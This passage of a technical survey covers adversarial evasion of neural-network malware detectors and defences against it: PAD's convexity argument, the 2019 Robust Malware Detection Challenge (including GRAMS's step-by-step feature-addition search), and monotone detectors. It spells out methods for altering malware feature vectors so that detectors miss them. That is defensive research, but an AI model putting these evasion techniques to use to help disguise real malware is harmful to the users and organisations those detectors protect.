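The organisers averaged the F1 scores of the five classes with equal weight. The entry scored 88.3% on unaltered malware and 63.0% on altered malware. Its final score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 73.6%, the highest in the contest. The 76.02% in the paper's abstract is the accuracy of a later five-network ensemble on the altered samples alone.

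Once the organisers had released the labels, the researchers measured the contribution of each part:

| Detector | F1 on unaltered malware | F1 on altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.9% | 35.0% |
| Binary inputs | 88.0% | 35.5% |
| Adversarial regularization | 88.0% | 58.9% |
| Both | 87.9% | 59.9% |
| Ensemble of five networks with both | 88.6% | 63.0% |

Adversarial regularization accounts for most of the improvement, and the ensemble adds about three points. The contest result is better evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks than the Drebin tests, because the researchers didn't know how the organisers had altered the samples. But the organisers didn't know the defence either, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against attacks designed for it.

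Training also showed signs of overfitting. After about ten passes through the training data, the loss on altered test samples rose sharply. The loss on unaltered ones changed little until nearly 100 passes, so a defender who monitored only those would have missed the problem.

In separate tests on Drebin, a similar ensemble framework detected an average of 89.1% of malware under nine white-box attacks, but it did not always beat a single adversarially trained network without the autoencoder. Under the Grosse attack, the ensemble detected 91.8% and the single network 60.8%. Under PGD-ℓ∞, the ensemble detected only 73.6% and the single network 90.4%.

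### How PAD combines attacks

PAD adds a second network that gives each app an alteration score, which is higher for apps that look less like ordinary ones. The system flags any app that the malware detector classifies as malicious. If the detector classifies an app as benign, the system accepts that result when the alteration score is below a cut-off and returns "not sure" when it is above, so that someone can examine the app. An attacker therefore has to evade both networks. In the main tests, Li and colleagues set the cut-off so that 5% of validation apps exceeded it.

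For a malware sample, the training search looks for a vector x̄ that maximises

L(θ, x̄, 1) − λ × ψ(x̄)

where ψ is the alteration score and λ is the weight the search gives to keeping that score low. PAD's stepwise mixture tries a PGD-ℓ1, a PGD-ℓ2 and a PGD-ℓ∞ move at every step. It rounds each result, keeps whichever gives the highest value, and continues from there. Li and Li instead ran each search to the end before choosing among them. The stepwise version can change many features at first and then make single changes.

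### PAD's convexity argument

A neural network's loss can have many peaks, and a gradient search may stop at a low one. PAD is designed to remove the extra peaks by making ψ convex, or bowl-shaped. Subtracting a steep enough bowl from the loss leaves a concave surface with a single peak, which a gradient search can climb without getting trapped.

Suppose the loss never curves upward by more than 4, and ψ always curves upward by at least 2. With λ = 3, the combined objective has a curvature of at most 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, so it curves downward everywhere. In general, the argument requires λ × M to exceed K, where M is the smallest upward curvature of ψ and K is a bound on the curvature of the loss.

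The loss must therefore have no kinks, so the researchers replaced the usual activation function with a smooth one. The bowl must also curve in every direction, and λ must be large enough. An attacker can choose a smaller λ, which brings back the uneven surface. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that making both networks more robust would force the attacker to use a larger λ.

Binary features cause a further difficulty because the single peak may lie at fractional values that no app can have. Rounding can then move the search away from the best valid vector. PAD addresses this by training the alteration detector to treat fractional inputs as anomalies.

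The researchers checked the curvature on 100 randomly chosen apps from each of two collections, Drebin and Malscan. Most values were near zero, and PAD produced some large negative ones. On Malscan, some positive values remained, which a concave surface can't have, so the condition didn't fully hold there.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is weak at practical settings. The theorem says that after T steps with d features, the share of the possible improvement that the search has yet to find is at most

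exp(−(T/d) × q)

where q depends on the curvatures and can't exceed 1. PAD uses 10,000 features, and the test version of the stepwise search runs for 100 steps. Even with q = 1, the theorem guarantees only about 1% of the possible improvement. A guarantee of 90% would take about 23,000 steps. The search may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. And a search that finds the worst alteration only tells the trainer what to fix; the trained detector may still miss it.

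### PAD's results

The table gives the percentage of malware detected under each attack. Where there is an alteration detector, the attacks take it into account too. The two Mimicry attacks use only the detectors' outputs, and the others are white-box. "Single" again means rFGSM training, and "mixture" means training on the worst of PGD-ℓ1, PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞.

| Attack | Drebin: single | Drebin: mixture | Drebin: PAD | Malscan: single | Malscan: mixture | Malscan: PAD |
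|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 44.5 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 6.0 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Worst of the three, repeated | 43.4 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 47.1 | 83.5 |
| Stepwise mixture | 57.8 | 84.1 | 94.5 | 28.8 | 78.4 | 97.5 |
| Mimicry×10 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 49.1 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Mimicry×30 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 53.7 |

PAD's advantage over ordinary mixture training is largest under the repeated attack, at 19 points on Drebin and 36 on Malscan. This attack uses the same three kinds of PGD move that PAD trains on. Under Mimicry×30, which neither detector trained on, the advantage shrinks to 4 points on Drebin and 1 on Malscan. PAD can also return "not sure", which the other two detectors can't.

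The stepwise mixture is a weaker attack than PGD-ℓ1 alone on all three detectors. Choosing the best move at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the best final result, and PGD-ℓ1 also ran for 500 steps instead of 100. On Malscan, PAD detected 84.9% of malware under PGD-ℓ1, 95.9% under PGD-ℓ2 and 99.5% under PGD-ℓ∞. If the convexity argument worked fully in practice, these searches should end up near the same peak. The spread suggests that the choice of search still matters, although rounding and step limits may explain part of it.

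These results match Li and Li's finding that mixture training leaves a detector vulnerable to repeated and imitation attacks. Deqiang Li is first author on both papers and on the AICS paper, so they aren't an independent replication.

Training PAD for ten more passes with the imitation attack Mimicry×30 raised detection under that attack on Drebin from 74.3% to 83.6%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set. Giving altered malware ten times as much weight in the original training raised detection to 85.3%, but lowered the F1 score on unaltered apps from 90.4% to 78.1%.

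## What happened when attackers and defenders were tested against each other in 2019?

In 2019, the MIT group behind the 2018 Windows experiment ran a contest in which some entrants altered malware to evade detectors and others trained detectors to resist it. Neither side knew what the other was preparing. The winning search, GRAMS, hid most of the malware from networks trained with rFGSM or BGA, the two most robust training methods in 2018. Networks trained with GRAMS were much harder to evade, but the published tests of those networks included no search stronger than GRAMS.

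### The rules

The Robust Malware Detection Challenge was part of a workshop at KDD 2019, a data-mining conference. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) describe the rules and results in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*. They include the organisers and the winning team, so their account isn't independent.

The organisers supplied 30,400 Windows files for training, half of them malicious, as vectors of 22,761 import features. Attackers received another 3,800 malicious files to alter. Both numbers match the 2018 experiment, so the contest probably reused its data.

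An attack entry was a set of altered vectors, one for each of the 3,800 files. A defence entry was a trained neural network. The instructions in ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge* allowed entrants to change the network's design but not to use another kind of model. Entrants received only feature vectors, so they didn't have to show that any altered program would run. Attackers could add features but not remove them, because the organisers had no source code and couldn't tell which features could safely be removed. The published rules include no limit on the number of additions.

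Attackers couldn't query the submitted detectors. ALFA-group suggested that attackers train their own robust network, alter the malware to evade it, and rely on the same alterations to evade the submitted detectors. The organisers also ran rFGSM, BGA and the Grosse attack on each detector with full knowledge of its weights. They planned to judge each detector by its F1 score against the strongest attack.

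### How GRAMS searches

A team from Delft University of Technology designed GRAMS ("greedy random accelerated multi-bit search") to avoid two weaknesses of earlier searches. Methods such as rFGSM raise the loss at fractional points, but the loss may be quite different once the features are rounded to 0 or 1. Searches that change one feature at a time avoid fractions but are slow, and the team found that reaching a peak in the loss could take hundreds of changes. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose just 8 features from 22,761.

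GRAMS uses the gradient to choose a group of features, then checks what the group does to the loss:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each feature, and set it to zero for every feature that the original malware had.
2. Flip the k features with the largest remaining gradients, ranked by absolute size. At the start, k is 8.
3. Compute the loss of the new binary vector. If the loss has risen, keep the changes and double k. Otherwise, discard them and halve k.
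4. Repeat until even a single flip fails to raise the loss.

In the earlier example, the malware sample has the vector [1,0,0,0,0] and the gradient [−0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3]. With k = 2, one step of GRAMS adds features 2 and 3, giving [1,1,1,0,0]. One step of BCA, the single-bit search from 2018, adds only feature 2, giving [1,1,0,0,0].

If the gradient of feature 1 were −0.9, GRAMS would still add features 2 and 3, because it ignores features that the malware already has. BCA would get stuck on feature 1, which is probably why it performed poorly in 2018.

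The doubling matters more as the search continues. Here is an invented run on a larger sample, in which every flip is an addition:

| Try | k | Loss before | Loss after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | keep, double k |
| 2 | 16 | 0.4 | 1.3 | keep, double k |
| 3 | 32 | 1.3 | 1.1 | discard, halve k |
| 4 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.5 | keep, double k |

After four tries, GRAMS has added 40 features, while a single-bit search could have added at most 4. The third try failed because 32 changes made together can interfere with each other in ways that the gradient doesn't predict. GRAMS can tolerate some wrong predictions because it only keeps changes that raise the actual loss.

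The contest software processed malware in batches of eight, and GRAMS uses the same k for the whole batch. It doubles k if any sample improves, and it keeps the best version found of each. Sharing k is fast, but the value may be too large for some samples and too small for others. Verwer and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic choice that needs further study.

### Random jumps and benign-like starting points

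The team's basic search, topk, stops at the first peak it reaches, and there may be higher peaks elsewhere. The team tried two ways of finding them.

The topk+ version runs the basic search, then makes random jumps. For each jump, it multiplies every entry of the gradient by a random number and flips between 1 and 20 of the features that now rank highest. After ten jumps in a row without improvement, it runs the basic search again from the best point so far.

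The version called topkr restarts the basic search from ten other points and keeps the best result. Starting points chosen completely at random worked poorly, so the team generated feature vectors that look more like benign programs. For example, if 30% of benign training files import a function, each generated vector has a 30% chance of including it. The team generated 20,000 vectors this way and kept 3,800 that at least three of five adversarially trained networks classified as benign. Each restart begins from one of these vectors with the malware's own features added.

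The generated vectors aren't copies of real programs, because the method draws each feature independently, ignoring which functions tend to occur together. Still, like the imitation attacks that got so much malware past Li and Li's Android detectors, topkr starts in a region that the detector already accepts. A search that starts from the malware has to reach that region first.

### What GRAMS found in the networks trained with rFGSM and BGA

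Before submitting anything, the team trained five networks and attacked each with full knowledge of its weights. The table gives the evasion rate over all malware. The false positive rates are calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of malicious and benign test files.

| Training method | No attack | rFGSM | topk | topk+ | topkr | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
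| rFGSM | 7.2% | 8.0% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 61.7% | 9% |
| BGA | 6.3% | 19.9% | 53.8% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 12% |
| topk | 5.3% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 22.2% | 11% |
| topk+ | 8.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 16.0% | 11% |
| topkr | 16.3% | 16.4% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 4% |

The rFGSM-trained network performed almost as well under the rFGSM attack as under no attack. GRAMS raised the evasion rate to 63.6%, so most of the apparent protection was due to rFGSM being a weak attack. The 35.0% evasion rate that the Grosse attack achieved against a similar network in 2018 was therefore probably far below the worst case. The BGA-trained network did even worse, with 90.8% of malware evading it under topkr.

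The team ran rFGSM for 50 steps, while topkr restarts its whole search ten times, so the two algorithms didn't use equal computation. That matters for judging which is more efficient, but it doesn't help a defender, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can run the longer search too.

Training with GRAMS helped a great deal. The topk+ network missed at most 16.0% of malware, about twice its miss rate without an attack. The topk network was almost perfectly resistant to the search used to train it but missed 22.2% under topkr, so training still left weaknesses that a better search could find.

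The topkr network missed 16.3% of unaltered malware, the most of the five, but its false positive rate was only about 4%, less than half that of any other. Both figures reflect that it flagged programs less readily. Its own attack raised the evasion rate by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the topk+ network. With a lower threshold for flagging programs, it might have been the most robust at the same false positive rate as the others, even though it had trained for only 30 passes through the data instead of 50.

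The team submitted topkr as its attack and a topk+ network as its defence. The topk+ network had the lower evasion rate under topkr, but the topkr network looked slightly better by the organisers' stated measure, with an F1 score of 87.8% under that attack compared with 86.3% for the topk+ network.

### The entries and the results

The attackers submitted four sets of altered malware:

- **GRAMS** used the topkr search.
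- **ENA**, the Elastic-Net Attack, trained a generator to propose changes for a batch of malware.
- **AGA**, the Additive GAN Attack, trained a generator and a discriminator against each other, with only additions allowed.
- **GwT**, or GAN with Tips, was another generative adversarial network, which its makers didn't describe in detail.

The defenders submitted five networks:

- **GRAMS** trained against the topk+ search.
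- **RC**, or random choice, chose among the GRAMS searches, rFGSM and BGA at random during training.
- **AME-AT** combined several networks in an attentive mixture of experts.
- **NNWC** and **NNNN** allowed only non-negative weights, so an added feature could never lower the malware score.

Verwer and colleagues say that nine teams took part, but fewer teams may have been behind the nine entries. The Delft team made at least two of them and probably submitted RC as well, since RC used the team's own searches.

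The table gives the evasion rate of each attack against each detector. The GRAMS, ENA, AGA and GwT columns show the submitted attacks, whose makers had never seen the detectors. The last three columns show the organisers' white-box attacks. The organisers included an undefended network and an rFGSM-trained network for comparison.

| Detector | No attack | GRAMS | ENA | AGA | GwT | rFGSM | BGA | Grosse |
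|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.9% | 93.9% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| rFGSM, as printed | 5.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| rFGSM, recalculated | 5% | 61% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 11% | 52% |
| AME-AT | 5.8% | 44.3% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| GRAMS | 8.0% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| NNWC | 10.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
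| NNNN | 5.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| RC | 6.8% | 27.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

### An apparent misprint in the rFGSM row

The printed row for the rFGSM-trained network matches the row for AME-AT in seven of eight cells. Two different networks are very unlikely to produce such a match, and it is inconsistent with the F1 scores in the same paper. Under GRAMS, AME-AT has an F1 score of 67.0% and the rFGSM-trained network has 51.9%. Under the Grosse attack, AME-AT has 91.7% and the rFGSM-trained network has 60.4%.

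The true evasion rates can be worked out from the F1 scores. Let r be the share of malware caught and f the number of false alarms divided by the number of malware samples. Then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f).

The ENA cell is the only one that differs from the AME-AT row, so it is probably correct. It gives r = 0.724, and the F1 score there is 0.790, so f is about 0.109. If the organisers used the same benign files in every column, f stays the same along the row. Under GRAMS, where F1 is 0.519, this gives

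r = 0.519 × 1.109 / (2 − 0.519) ≈ 0.39.

The network therefore caught about 39% of the malware altered by GRAMS and missed about 61%. The same calculation gives 52% for the Grosse attack and 11% for BGA. The formula matches the printed figures for the AME-AT row. The Delft team's test also supports the correction, since topkr evaded its rFGSM-trained network 61.7% of the time.

The Grosse attack actually got about half the malware past an rFGSM-trained network, more than it got past the 2018 network. The error in the printed row makes it look as if the attack barely affected the rFGSM-trained network.

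### White-box attacks that missed what a blind attack found

The organisers' attacks had full access to AME-AT's weights, but none of them raised its evasion rate above 6.3%. GRAMS, with no access to them, reached 44.3%, and ENA reached 29.6%. Verwer and colleagues call it surprising that GRAMS did better than attacks with so much more information.

One plausible explanation is that AME-AT masked its gradients, as Kouzemtchenko's distilled Android networks did, but there is no published test of this.

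The choice of attacks also decided how the defences ranked. Here is each defence's lowest F1 score under the two groups of attacks, with false positive rates calculated as before:

| Defence | Lowest F1, organisers' attacks | Lowest F1, submitted attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AME-AT | 91.7% | 67.0% | 11% |
| RC | 90.9% | 79.7% | 10% |
| GRAMS | 89.5% | 92.2% | 11% |
| NNNN | 88.3% | 90.1% | 20% |
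| NNWC | 88.0% | 91.7% | 14% |

If the organisers had relied only on their own attacks, AME-AT would have won. Under the submitted attacks, it came last.

RC was trained against several attacks, using the GRAMS searches for some of its training and weaker searches for the rest. GRAMS evaded it 27.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the network trained with topk+ alone. This may be because RC's searches were chosen at random, so many updates used altered malware that was far from the worst case. However, the Delft team says it spent extra computing time on the network it submitted, so the two networks may also have differed in how thoroughly they were trained.

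### Why two generator-based attacks failed completely

AGA evaded the undefended network 94.2% of the time and GwT 100%, but both rates fell to 0% against every defended network. The attacks even made malware easier for the defenders to detect. The GRAMS-trained network missed 8.0% of unaltered malware, but none after AGA or GwT had altered the files.

Verwer and colleagues suggest that many of the altered samples were unusual vectors, such as one with every feature switched on. An undefended network may classify such a vector as benign, as MalGAN's targets may have done, but a network trained on heavily altered malware quickly learns to flag it.

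AGA and GwT show that an attack's success against an undefended network is almost useless for predicting its success against a defended one. GwT had the highest evasion rate against the undefended network and, with AGA, the lowest against all the others. Their failure doesn't prove that generators are poor attackers. ENA also trained a generator, and it got more than a quarter of the malware past AME-AT and the rFGSM-trained network. AGA and GwT had only one blind attempt, whereas MalGAN learned from the target's verdicts.

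### The tie between GRAMS and NNNN

The *Robust Malware Detection Challenge* page lists two winning teams in the defence track, one from Delft and the other made up of Changming Xu, Ananditha Raghunath, Steven Jorgensen and Karla Mejia. Verwer and colleagues explain that GRAMS had the better F1 scores and that the organisers also declared NNNN a winner for its resistance to evasion. The Delft team's announcement, TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, says that it won both tracks and doesn't mention the tie.

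Under the original rule, GRAMS would have won alone, with a lowest F1 score of 89.5% against 88.3% for NNNN. NNNN missed 5.4% of unaltered malware, and no addition-only attack can raise that rate on the same files, because adding features can't lower the score the network gives a file. The GRAMS-trained network's highest evasion rate in the contest was 9.7%, under the Grosse attack, but a better attack might exceed it. In the team's local test, topkr with full knowledge had reached 16.0% against a network trained in the same way. The organisers didn't run GRAMS as a white-box attack on the submitted networks, so the contest table probably makes the GRAMS defence look safer than it was.

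NNNN's low evasion rate came with about twice as many false alarms. The false alarms also complicate its comparison with NNWC, which used the same idea in a network about 200 times smaller. Verwer and colleagues suggest that the larger network could fit the boundary between malware and benign programs more finely. But NNNN flagged about 20% of benign files and NNWC about 14%, so NNNN may have caught more malware partly because it flagged more files of every kind.

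### Unaltered malware would have won the attack track

The organisers ranked each attack by its lowest evasion rate against any submitted defence. GRAMS won with 2.0%, its rate against NNNN. ENA scored 1.6%, and the two remaining attacks scored 0%. Verwer and colleagues acknowledge that an entrant who returned the 3,800 files unchanged would have scored 5.4% and won.

This happened because the lowest figure always came from NNNN, a network for which additions could only make a file look more suspicious. The best move against it is to add nothing, so the rule favoured the entrants whose additions raised suspicion the least. An attacker who knew the target could keep the original file when additions didn't help, but the entrants had to submit one version of each file for all the detectors.

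Grosse and colleagues count only malware that the detector had caught before the attack. Scoring this way would give unaltered files zero, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because every attack would also score zero against NNNN and the track would end in a tie. Averaging the ordinary evasion rates over the five submitted networks works better. GRAMS would still have won, and its win would have reflected success at evading detectors. It averages 16.4%, compared with 8.6% for ENA, 7.4% for unaltered malware, and 0% for AGA and GwT.

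### How much nine entries can show

With 3,800 malware samples, the margin of error on each evasion rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The comparison of training methods is less certain, because each method is represented by a single network. Another team might have trained a much better mixture of experts than AME-AT, or a worse GRAMS defence.

One network is still enough to disprove a claim of robustness. GRAMS got most of the malware past an rFGSM-trained network in both the local test and the contest, so low evasion under rFGSM isn't a sign that such a network is safe. Showing that the GRAMS-trained network is robust is harder, because it would require evidence about attacks that the entrants didn't think of, and only four sets of altered malware were available.

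Verwer and colleagues are more hopeful and conclude that attacks don't seem to transfer from one defence to another, but their results only partly support this. GRAMS transferred well to AME-AT, RC and the rFGSM-trained network, all of which had substantial gaps. It failed against the non-negative networks and the network trained with GRAMS. An attacker who expected a defended target and searched hard could still do a lot of damage without seeing the detector.

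The contest also allowed each side only one move. Real attackers can find out that a file has been blocked and try again, which is how MalGAN recovered after each round of retraining. The 2025 Android contest organised by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues came closer to this because its attack had access to each detector's scores. It also set a 1% limit on false positives, which none of the five networks submitted in 2019 would have met, since they flagged roughly 10% to 20% of benign files at the thresholds used. But the 2025 organisers chose the attack themselves, so there were no rival attackers to look for what they had missed. The sample of defences was also small, as in 2019, since Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues list only five submitted methods that met the limit.

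## Would a detector whose score can never fall be better than adversarial training?

In a monotone detector, adding a feature can never lower the malware score. If attackers can add any number of features but remove none, a monotone detector is the better choice in principle, because the ideal result of adversarial training is itself monotone. However, a monotone detector can't treat ordinary benign content as evidence that a program is harmless. Adversarial training can still use that evidence when attackers can add only a few features.

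### The worst case for a linear detector

Suppose a linear detector has four features, with weights of 3, 1, −2 and −1.5, and adds a constant of −1, called the bias, to every score. It flags any program that scores above 0. Malware with only the first two features scores −1 + 3 + 1 = 3.

The attacker's best move is to add every absent feature that has a negative weight, and no others. Here, adding features 3 and 4 lowers the score to 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the detector misses the malware.

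In the worst case, every negative weight counts, because the malware either has that feature already or the attacker adds it. With unlimited additions, this gives:

worst-case score = bias + sum of all negative weights + sum of the positive weights of the features present

The first two terms are the same for every program, and in the example they add up to −1 − 3.5 = −4.5. The worst-case score is therefore the score of another linear detector, with a bias of −4.5 and weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0. This detector is monotone because it has no negative weights.

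| Program | Features present | Original score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1, 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Benign program A | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Benign program B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

### Why the ideal adversarially trained detector is monotone

The worst-case score is monotone for any detector, including a neural network. Let f(x) be a detector's score for feature vector x, and let m(x) be the lowest score in the allowed set S(x). If x′ has all the features of x and some more, then an attacker can also reach every vector in S(x′) from x, so S(x) contains S(x′). The minimum over S(x′) therefore can't be lower than the minimum over S(x), which means m(x′) is at least m(x).

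Now suppose a defender replaces f with m and judges both by the min-max objective, which counts the worst loss for malware and the ordinary loss for benign programs:

- **Malware.** The worst-case score of f on a malware sample is m(x). The worst-case score of m is also m(x), because adding features can't lower m any further. The loss is the same.
- **Benign programs.** S(x) includes x itself, so m(x) is never higher than f(x). The loss is the same or lower.

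With unlimited additions, m is therefore at least as good as f on any set of programs. In the table, the original detector gives program A a score of 2 and wrongly flags it, while m gives it −1.5 and passes it. m still misses the malware, which scores −0.5, but raising the bias of m from −4.5 to −3.5 would raise that score to 0.5. m would then catch the malware whatever the attacker added, and would still pass program A.

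For a linear detector, it is easy to compute m, the lowest score that allowed additions can give a program. For a neural network, computing m exactly could require checking every vector in the allowed set, and a network of the same size might not be able to represent m. Adversarial training searches for the worst case and can miss it. Adding features never lowers a monotone detector's score, so ordinary training on unaltered malware already uses the worst-case loss.

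If adversarial training succeeds, the network should therefore behave somewhat like a monotone one. The GRAMS-trained network in the 2019 contest behaved this way, missing less malware after the submitted attacks had added features than before.

Negative weights can still be useful if the attacker can add only a few features. In the example, adding one feature can lower the malware's score only to 3 − 2 = 1, so the original detector still catches it. That detector also passes benign program B, which the monotone detector with the raised bias would flag.

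### How to build a monotone detector

The simplest way to build such a detector as a neural network is to forbid negative weights in every layer. Adding a feature then can't lower any neuron's weighted sum, and a neuron's output never falls when that sum rises. Biases can still be negative, because the attacker can't change them. The network must have a single output, for malice, because added features could raise a separate benign output like the one in the original Grosse network. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed non-negative weights to improve resistance in some settings, including malware detection.

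The constraint must apply to every layer. When Herzog and colleagues applied it only to the output layer of a Grosse-type network, their strongest attack still hid all the malware the network had detected, because adding features could lower the outputs of earlier layers.

Decision trees need a different method. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. When a tree splits on a feature, XGBoost sets bounds on the predictions in each branch. Suppose programs without a certain import get 0.2 and programs with it get 0.6. XGBoost might then keep predictions in the first branch at or below 0.4 and those in the second at or above 0.4, so that later splits can't reverse the order. Adding a feature therefore can't lower any tree's output, so it can't lower the sum.

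Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, uses max-pooling. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network converts each list into 200 non-negative values. For each position, MalSets keeps only the largest value among all the app's features. The malware score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights.

Here is an invented version with two positions instead of 200, and output weights of 2 and 1:

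| Features in the app | Largest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 0.1] and [0.2, 0.4] | [0.9, 0.4] | 2.2 |
| The same, plus [0.3, 0.7] | [0.9, 0.7] | 2.5 |
| The same, plus [0.1, 0.1] | [0.9, 0.7] | 2.5 |

Adding a feature can't lower a maximum. The small network can have negative weights because it processes each feature separately, so an added feature doesn't change the values for those already there. This gives MalSets more freedom than a network whose weights must all be non-negative.

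The same idea works for programs observed while they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes models in which each new line in a program's activity log can only raise the estimated probability of malware.

### What Gimenez and colleagues prove

A detector can resist added features even if they can lower its score. Suppose it flags every sample that scores above 0, and an attacker can lower one malware sample's score from 3 to 2 but no further. The detector still flags that sample.

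In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) call a detector robust if no permitted change to a program it flags can bring the score below the threshold. They prove that a detector is robust if permitted changes never lower any feature and the detector is monotone, meaning its score never falls when features rise. Addition-only attacks on binary features meet the first condition by definition, so any monotone detector is robust to them.

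Their second result is a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. The proof assumes that permitted changes never lower a robust detector's score, but this doesn't follow from their definition of robustness, as the example of a score falling from 3 to 2 shows. The proof works if one replaces the score with the verdict, counting malicious as 1 and benign as 0. Permitted changes can never turn a robust detector's verdict from 1 to 0, so the verdict is monotone.

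A detector is therefore robust in this sense to addition-only attacks if and only if its verdict is monotone. A monotone score is sufficient but not necessary. Herzog and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the paper as showing that a score that never decreases is necessary and sufficient. They describe the difference correctly when they introduce MalSets, noting that it guarantees more than robustness requires.

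The converse is also of limited use for building detectors, because the transformed features could be just the original detector's score, and any detector is monotone in its own score. Someone who doesn't already have a robust detector still has to find good features.

### The cost in two experiments from 2018

Kouzemtchenko trained a version of the Grosse network on the Drebin collection without allowing negative weights. The Grosse attack hid 96.7% of the malware from his undefended network but none from this version. Both networks missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, but removing negative weights raised the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. If malware made up the same share of his test data as of the whole collection, F1 fell from about 94% to 89%.

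He also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to recover some accuracy. The best of these networks did worse than the fully constrained one on every measure. One reason he considered may have been that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one, so a weight that incurs only a small penalty can still have a large effect. Penalties designed to address this didn't help much either.

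Incer and colleagues measured a larger drop in performance on Windows programs. They used 1.1 million files that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014, with about 200,000 binary features, some of which came from running the files in a sandbox. Before training, they dropped the types of features they judged an attacker could easily switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000 features.

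They also rewrote some features so that attackers could easily change them only in the suspicious direction. A count of opened files became a series of yes/no features such as "opened at least 32 files". A trusted digital signature is evidence that a program is benign, so they reversed that feature, making it 1 if a particular trusted company has not signed the file. An attacker can easily strip a signature, which turns the feature on, but would struggle to obtain one. A monotone detector can therefore use some evidence that a program is benign, if the attacker can't fake it.

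For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone trees caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and ordinary trees caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as the detection given up for security. However, the ordinary trees used all 200,000 features and the monotone trees used only half of them, so the difference reflects both the monotone constraint and the smaller feature set. Training ordinary trees on the reduced features would have separated the two effects.

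### The 30-month Android test

The test by Herzog and colleagues is much harder. They used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024 and labelled an app malicious if at least two VirusTotal engines flagged it. About 10% of the apps were malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, tuned it on apps from the first half of 2022 and tested it on apps from the following 30 months. Each month, they updated every detector with the correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those it was least certain about.

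Each of five attacks could add as many as 100 code fragments from benign apps to every malicious app. The table gives the share of detected malware that each attack hid from the Grosse-type network, averaged over the test period.

| How the attack chooses fragments | Evasion |
|---|---|
| At random, without knowing the features | 49.5% |
| At random, from fragments that add a feature the detector uses | 76.8% |
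| At random, keeping only those that lower the score (EvadeDroid) | 99.4% |
| By a search guided by the detector's responses (AdvDroidZero) | 30.2% |
| By greatest reduction in the score, with full knowledge of the model (APG) | 100% |

None of the attacks evaded any monotone detector. This mainly confirms that the software works, because the attacks only add features and adding features can't lower a monotone detector's score. The experiment is more informative about how much F1 score a detector loses by being monotone. The table below compares the F1 scores of four ordinary detectors with those of monotone versions of the same design. APG is the strongest attack.

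| Design | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under APG | Monotone, with or without APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| Grosse-type network | 37.5% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Max-pooled network | 48.1% | 2.3% | 38.4% (MalSets) |

Making the Grosse-type network monotone lowers its F1 score by 24 points, compared with about 5 in Kouzemtchenko's experiment. His network used all 545,333 Drebin features, while this one used the 10,000 most useful to a linear model. But increasing the number of features to 100,000 raised the monotone network's F1 score only to 16.7%, so the choice of features explains little of the difference. The newer apps, the weaker definition of malware and the time gap between training and testing may matter more.

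A network that adds up non-negative contributions also has trouble with large apps, because each harmless feature may raise the score a little and can never lower it. The apps in this collection had a median of 199 features, but one had 36,265, and a large benign app could outscore a small malicious one by having more features. Max-pooling limits this problem because it takes the largest value instead of adding up many small ones.

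Without an attack, MalSets scores slightly higher than the ordinary Grosse-type network, at 38.4% against 37.5%, and attackers can't evade it by adding features. It still scores almost 10 points below its unconstrained form, a much smaller loss than the Grosse-type network's 24 points.

Max-pooling may not account for all of the improvement over the non-negative Grosse-type network, because the two designs were trained with different settings. MalSets' F1 score on the tuning months fell from 76.9% to 65.8% when Herzog and colleagues trained it with the Grosse-type network's settings. The text encoder matters less than one might expect. A monotone max-pooled network without it, restricted to the same 10,000 features as the Grosse-type network, still reached 36.9%.

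### When the lost benign evidence matters

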